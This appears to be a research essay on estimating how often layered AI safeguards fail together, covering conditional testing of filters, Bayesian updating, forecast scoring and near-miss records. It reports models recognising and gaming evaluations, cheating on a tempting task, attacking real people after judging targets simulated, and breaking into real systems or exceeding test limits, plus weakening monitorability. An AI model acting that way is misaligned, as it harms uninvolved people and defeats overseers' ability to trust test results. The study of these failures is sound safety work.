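|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 1% | 30% | 60% | 0.18% |
| Expert who knows the 1% but moves only halfway | 1% | 15.5% | 30.5% | 0.05% |
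| Expert who says 5% instead of 1% and moves only halfway | 5% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 0.28% |

The first expert's total is almost four times too low. The second expert makes an additional mistake and, by luck, gets closer to the truth. If the developer has measured the ordinary failure probabilities well, experts have less room to overstate them, so under-updating is more likely to leave the total too low. Yudkowsky's charge may therefore apply best to the chains with the best test data, provided the safeguards' failures are connected.

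A developer that wants a low total also has a reason to list more safeguards, just as a motivated sceptic lists more stages. Two parts of one safeguard can look like two safeguards. For example, OpenAI's fast classifier and the slower model behind it both have to work for the system to block anything. If the classifier misses 10% of dangerous conversations and the slower model misses 10% of those it receives, the pair misses 19%. Listing them as successive safeguards and multiplying their miss rates would give 1%.

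Requests that bypass the whole chain, such as those on platforms that Anthropic's classifiers did not cover, always make the product too low. If 1% of dangerous requests bypass it, the share that gets through rises only from 14.7% to 15.5% in the rare-language example, but from one in a million to one in a hundred with the three excellent safeguards. The cautious expert's estimate of 0.000125, which was 125 times too high for the chain itself, is 80 times too low for the whole system.

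### How much evidence there is of a general bias

Yudkowsky gives two examples, and only Silver's has a known outcome. Trump's nomination is some evidence against Silver's figure, since it was about seven times as likely to happen if its chance was 11% as if it was 1.6%. But Yudkowsky chose the case after Trump had started winning. Someone who gave any of Trump's rivals a 50% chance at each of six steps would also have reached 1.6%, but the rival would have lost and nobody would have written about the forecast. To test whether the method is biased, one would need a set of chained forecasts selected without knowing their outcomes.

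Kaufman asked for more examples and offered one where the method works. Companies often estimate what share of people will complete a process, such as buying something on a website, by estimating the share who get through each step and multiplying the results. He says this does much better than guessing the overall share. However, a company can usually count how many of the people who reach each step go on to the next. The success of these estimates therefore supports the multiplication, which was never really in doubt, but gives little support to chains based on judgement.

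Forecasters' experience is more relevant to the problem. A commenter quoted under Yudkowsky's post recalls that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting tournament, split questions into stages all the time, and that nobody seemed to consider this inaccurate. Another forecaster has said that the method usually lowers estimates that are too high, because people exaggerate the chance that a dramatic event will follow from a warning sign. Both accounts are recollections with no scores to support them, and the second forecaster's longest chain had only four steps.

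Multiplying people's probabilities for each step tends to give a lower risk than the same people give when asked directly. This was true of the superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's steps, of one of his reviewers and of Bates's survey. People may adjust too little for the earlier failures when they judge later steps, or the steps may leave out some routes to catastrophe. Alternatively, the products may be right and people may overestimate the risk when asked about it directly.

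One critic looked for signs of the bias in the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers. Reviewers who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high probabilities for others, and 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of steps were positive. The critic warned against putting much trust in the result, partly because the correlations aren't independent. The correlations suggest that a general outlook, such as a belief that society copes badly with strong incentives, influences several answers at once. But a pessimistic or optimistic reviewer could still condition each answer perfectly on the earlier steps, so the correlations don't show that anyone updated too little.

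Another commenter's calculation doesn't prove the bias, even if his figures were right. He supposed that a good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first step, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50% for the sixth, and concluded that the chance of getting through all six steps without an underestimate is only 8%. But one underestimate wouldn't necessarily make the whole product too low, because overestimates at other steps could outweigh it.

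## How can these judgements be checked against evidence?

The dispute over multiplying experts' answers matters less when a developer can measure how often a safeguard fails once the earlier ones have failed. An AI company can test its chatbot's safeguards thousands of times, so for common kinds of request it can often replace the expert's estimate, or at least correct it. For rarer events, it has to score the experts on other questions to judge how far to trust them.

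### Test the filter on what refusal training missed

To measure how often the filter fails once refusal training has failed, a developer sends the model harmful requests, keeps the harmful answers it gives, and runs the filter on those. If refusal training fails on 1% of 10,000 requests, the model gives 100 harmful answers. If the filter then fails on 10% of those answers, it lets 10 through.

The developer could instead get a model without refusal training to answer all 10,000 requests and run the filter on every answer. That would measure the filter's ordinary failure probability, which might be 2%, and the 100 answers that matter would barely affect the result. The right test cases for human review are the ones that both earlier safeguards missed. Only 10 of the 10,000 requests produced such a case, so collecting 100 would take 100,000 requests.

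Checking these judgements also requires finding the harmful answers that the filter missed. When the filter blocks an answer, the log shows that refusal training failed and the filter worked, but a harmful answer that gets past both looks like any other conversation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a monitor that searched for cheating by models during tests. The institute estimated the monitor's miss rate using examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. This estimate could be too low, because cheating that people overlook may also be harder for a monitor to spot.

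### How many cases are enough?

In the example, all the safeguards so far fail together on one request in 1,000. A developer who sends 1,000 requests still has a 37% chance of seeing no joint failure. If n independent cases produce no failures, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. The developer therefore needs 3,000 requests without a joint failure to conclude that the rate is below about one in 1,000, and three million to conclude that it is below one in a million.

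Looking only at missed cases does not solve this problem. The same 3,000 requests produce about 30 harmful answers. If the filter catches all 30, its conditional failure probability is below about 10%, so the combined failure probability is below about 1% × 10%, which is again one in 1,000. This approach saves work later, because the developer can test every new version of the filter on the same 30 answers. The developer can also collect more answers by using known jailbreaks, but the result will then apply to people who use those jailbreaks. Once the developer retrains the model, the old answers may no longer resemble the new model's.

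### Revising a judged number

With only 20 or 30 missed cases, it makes sense to combine the results with the expert's judgement. A convenient way is to express the judgement as a beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of imaginary failures and successes. Suppose the expert puts the filter's conditional failure probability at 0.3 and is about as sure as someone who had seen 3 failures and 7 successes. The matching beta(3, 7) distribution gives a 90% chance that the true value is between 0.10 and 0.55.

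The developer then tests the filter on 20 missed cases and it fails on 2. Adding the real cases to the imaginary ones gives beta(5, 25), with a mean of

(3 + 2) / (10 + 20) = 0.17

and a 90% interval from 0.07 to 0.29. If refusal training fails on 1% of requests, the joint failure probability falls from 0.3% to 0.17%.

The answer depends heavily on how sure the expert was.

| The judgement counts as | Distribution before the test | Mean before | Mean after 2 failures in 20 |
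|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cases | beta(0.6, 1.4) | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 10 cases | beta(3, 7) | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 100 cases | beta(30, 70) | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Few experts could say how many cases their opinion is worth. An analyst can find out by asking them, before the test, what their estimate would be if the filter caught all 20. If an expert's estimate would drop to 0.10, their judgement is worth 10 cases. If it would drop only to 0.25, their judgement is worth 100.

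Nuclear analysts combine generic estimates with plant records in much the same way. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want AI developers to keep updating their risk models too, using evaluations, incidents and the results of simulated attacks.

### Test cases with a shared origin

The 3/n rule and the beta calculation both assume that test cases are independent. Suppose someone builds a test set of 300 prompts by rewording 30 jailbreaks ten times each. If all ten versions of a jailbreak succeed or fail together, the set contains only 30 independent cases. If a filter then catches every prompt, the developer might think the test shows a failure rate below about 1%, but the results only support a limit of about 10%.

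A gap in the test set is a more serious problem, because it can hide the connection between safeguards. In the rare-language example, if all the test prompts are in common languages, refusal training will fail on 10% of them, and the filter and human review will each fail on 10% of the cases that the earlier safeguards missed. Testing on missed cases is the right method, but here it will seem to confirm that the safeguards fail independently, with a joint failure probability of 0.1% instead of the correct 14.7%.

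### Models that recognise a test

A model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in each, which can distort the results for several safeguards at once. If it behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, its training looks successful, the monitor flags little, and human reviewers see nothing alarming.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening. The full study, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one test. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety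 tests* (2026) describes how Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within months.

A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without behaving differently, and there is less evidence about whether its behaviour changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. It cheated 7% of the time when an added line told it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covers one task, so peralice calls it tentative.

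Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. By its measure, this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody knows which way to correct the test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

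Correcting for a model's belief that it is being tested could make its behaviour look better or worse. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. Believing it was in a test seems to have given it an excuse to behave worse. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation.

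Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 70% chance that a model is safe, a 20% chance that it misbehaves in one test in ten, and a 10% chance that it would misbehave in real use but never in a test. After 50 tests without misbehaviour, the chance that it misbehaves in one test in ten has fallen to about 0.1%. But the chance that it would misbehave only in real use has risen from 10% to 12.5%, and further tests of the same kind can't lower it.

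Testing a filter on stored harmful answers avoids part of the problem, because the model can't affect the result by behaving well. But the test gives only the filter's failure rate on those answers, so how often the model would produce such answers in real use remains uncertain.

### Scoring forecasts that may never count

A developer that can't measure a probability can still check which experts have been right before. A common method is the quadratic score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of whether the filter will fail once refusal training has failed can be scored only after refusal training fails.

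Leaving out the void forecasts doesn't in itself encourage dishonest answers. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that if a scoring rule rewards accurate ordinary forecasts, applying it only when a forecast's condition occurs rewards accurate conditional forecasts. Scoring this way doesn't reward accurate forecasts of what would happen if someone forced the condition to occur, but this matters little here because the chain rule uses the filter's failure rate after refusal training has actually failed.

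The main obstacle is having too few scored cases. Suppose the true conditional probability is 0.1, one expert says 0.1 and another says 0.3. The first expert's score is better by 0.04 per case on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the average lead reaches twice its standard error after around 36 scored cases. Collecting that many would take about 3,600 requests in a test where refusal training fails on 1% of requests, which is manageable, but about 3,600 years for a disaster whose first step has a 1% chance of happening each year.

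Waiting for joint failures also provides little evidence. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic failure of every safeguard at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. Ten years without such a failure would shift the odds between the two estimates by only about 1%.

### Questions with known answers

Experts can be scored sooner on questions whose answers the analyst already has. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* did this with general-knowledge questions and a quadratic score. Measurements of AI safeguards could provide more relevant questions. An analyst could tell experts how often each of Yang's two AI judges missed a dangerous action, then ask how often the second missed one that the first had missed. An expert who repeats the second judge's overall miss rate has assumed that the judges' misses are independent. The analyst would need unpublished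 results, though, or the questions would mainly reveal who had read the paper.

Werner and Roger Cooke reviewed ways of scoring judgements of dependence. Such scores are useful because, in the Dutch rainfall study, people who were good at judging single quantities were not necessarily good at judging dependence. It is still an assumption that someone who understands how two AI judges overlap also understands how a determined attacker gets past a filter and a human reviewer.

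Some mistakes can be detected without knowing the outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a test for AI forecasters that checks whether the three probabilities in a chain multiply to the joint probability the forecaster gives directly, with an allowance for random error. For example, an expert might give 10%, 15% and 50% for the steps, which multiply to 0.75%, but give 3% for the whole chain. If random error typically moves an answer of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, and other answers in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), it would typically produce a gap of about 0.9 points between the two figures. The actual gap is 2.25 points, so the expert probably judges the whole chain differently from its parts.

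The outcome can be years away, but judgements can be checked for coherence before then, by testing whether they contradict each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applied such checks to AI forecasts of share returns several years ahead. Coherent answers can still be wrong, but in some forecasting studies, giving more weight to people who did well on coherence problems improved the average forecast.

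### Conditional questions about the near future

Another approach is to find earlier events that should change the experts' minds. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and for events that would greatly change that estimate. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or assuming an earlier event in the tree had happened. The interviews produced 75 questions, such as whether AI systems will, by 2030, freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year.

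Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or didn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to calculate how much each question could be expected to change a person's estimate of extinction risk. A question scores low if its event is almost certain not to happen, even if the event would change that estimate completely. Among questions that will be settled by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

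That result shows that the interviews found questions the forecasters consider informative, but not that the forecasters are right about what the events would mean. McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody knows whether people make accurate conditional forecasts, and that their forecasters often committed the conjunction fallacy at first. The first check will come in 2030, when the institute could ask participants for new estimates and see whether they changed their minds as they had predicted. That would test how well participants predict their own changes of mind, but not whether their estimates of extinction are accurate.

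Forecasts can be scored against outcomes when the questions can be settled within months. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament on a public forecasting website, was planned to include about 60 conditional questions over 14 months. Forecasters predicted an event both assuming that another event would happen and assuming that it wouldn't, so one of the two forecasts would always be void. Forecasters could similarly predict whether a new model's filter will stop most of the answers if outside testers get past the model's refusals in its first month.

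It is unclear how far success on such questions carries over to forecasting distant or extreme events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. Their short-term records therefore give little reason to prefer either group's view of long-term risks. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, how short-term accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years will not be clear until the questions about 2030 are settled.

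### Conditional prediction markets

In a conditional prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and they get their money back if a stated condition isn't met. The price is an estimate of the event's probability given that condition, made by traders who lose money if they are wrong. However, if the condition has a 1% chance of being met, each trade has a 99% chance of being refunded, so traders have little reason to study the question.

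Refunds also let traders manipulate a market that guides a decision. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, point out that trades on a rejected option are void. Someone who wants to stop a product launch could buy contracts predicting that it will cause harm, push up the price until the company cancels the launch, and get the money back. This is less of a danger when the condition is the failure of refusal training, because the market doesn't decide whether that happens.

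Another problem is confounding, where something else links the condition to the outcome. Suppose a company has 100 products that attract skilled attackers and 100 that don't. It adds an extra filter to 80 of the first kind and 20 of the second. Without the filter, the risk of serious harm is 20% for the first kind and 2% for the second, and the filter halves both. Harm will then occur with 8.2% of the products that have the filter and 5.6% of those that don't. A perfectly accurate market would give these figures, and a manager who took the difference between them as the effect of the filter would remove a safeguard that works.

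The link is not a problem when estimating a chain of failures, because that estimate should reflect the attackers' skill. But to decide whether to add or remove the filter, the company would do better to choose at random which products have it and compare the results.

### Records of near misses

A near miss happens when one or more safeguards fail and a later one prevents the harm. Near misses are more common than disasters, so evaluators can use them to learn how likely later safeguards are to fail after earlier ones have, before all of them fail at once. UK AISI recorded a possible example during a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information.

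An analyst who simply counts near misses will usually overestimate the later safeguard, because its successes are easier to notice than its failures. Suppose refusal training fails 100 times, and the filter stops 70 of the answers and misses 30. If the company later discovers only 10 of those 30, it will record 10 failures in 80 cases, or 12.5%, when the true rate is 30%.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates that the size of the search matters. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It later realised that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found the same four incidents and no others as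 serious.

Finding all four again is encouraging but weak evidence that the search misses little. With no misses in four cases, the exact version of the 3/n calculation gives an upper bound of 53% on the miss rate. The four cases also weren't independent, because they all came from tests built by one outside partner. And Claude saw only the transcripts that the first scan had flagged, so the second stage could not catch what the first one missed.

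These incidents also can't show how often the company's cybersecurity safeguards fail, because the safeguards were off, as is normal in such tests. The same is true of the July test of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs. The company could learn more by running the safeguards on the nine saved transcripts. If the safeguards caught all nine, their failure rate on such cases would be below about 28%. That limit would be higher if the runs were too alike to count as nine separate cases. This still wouldn't show what the model would have tried next if a safeguard had blocked it.
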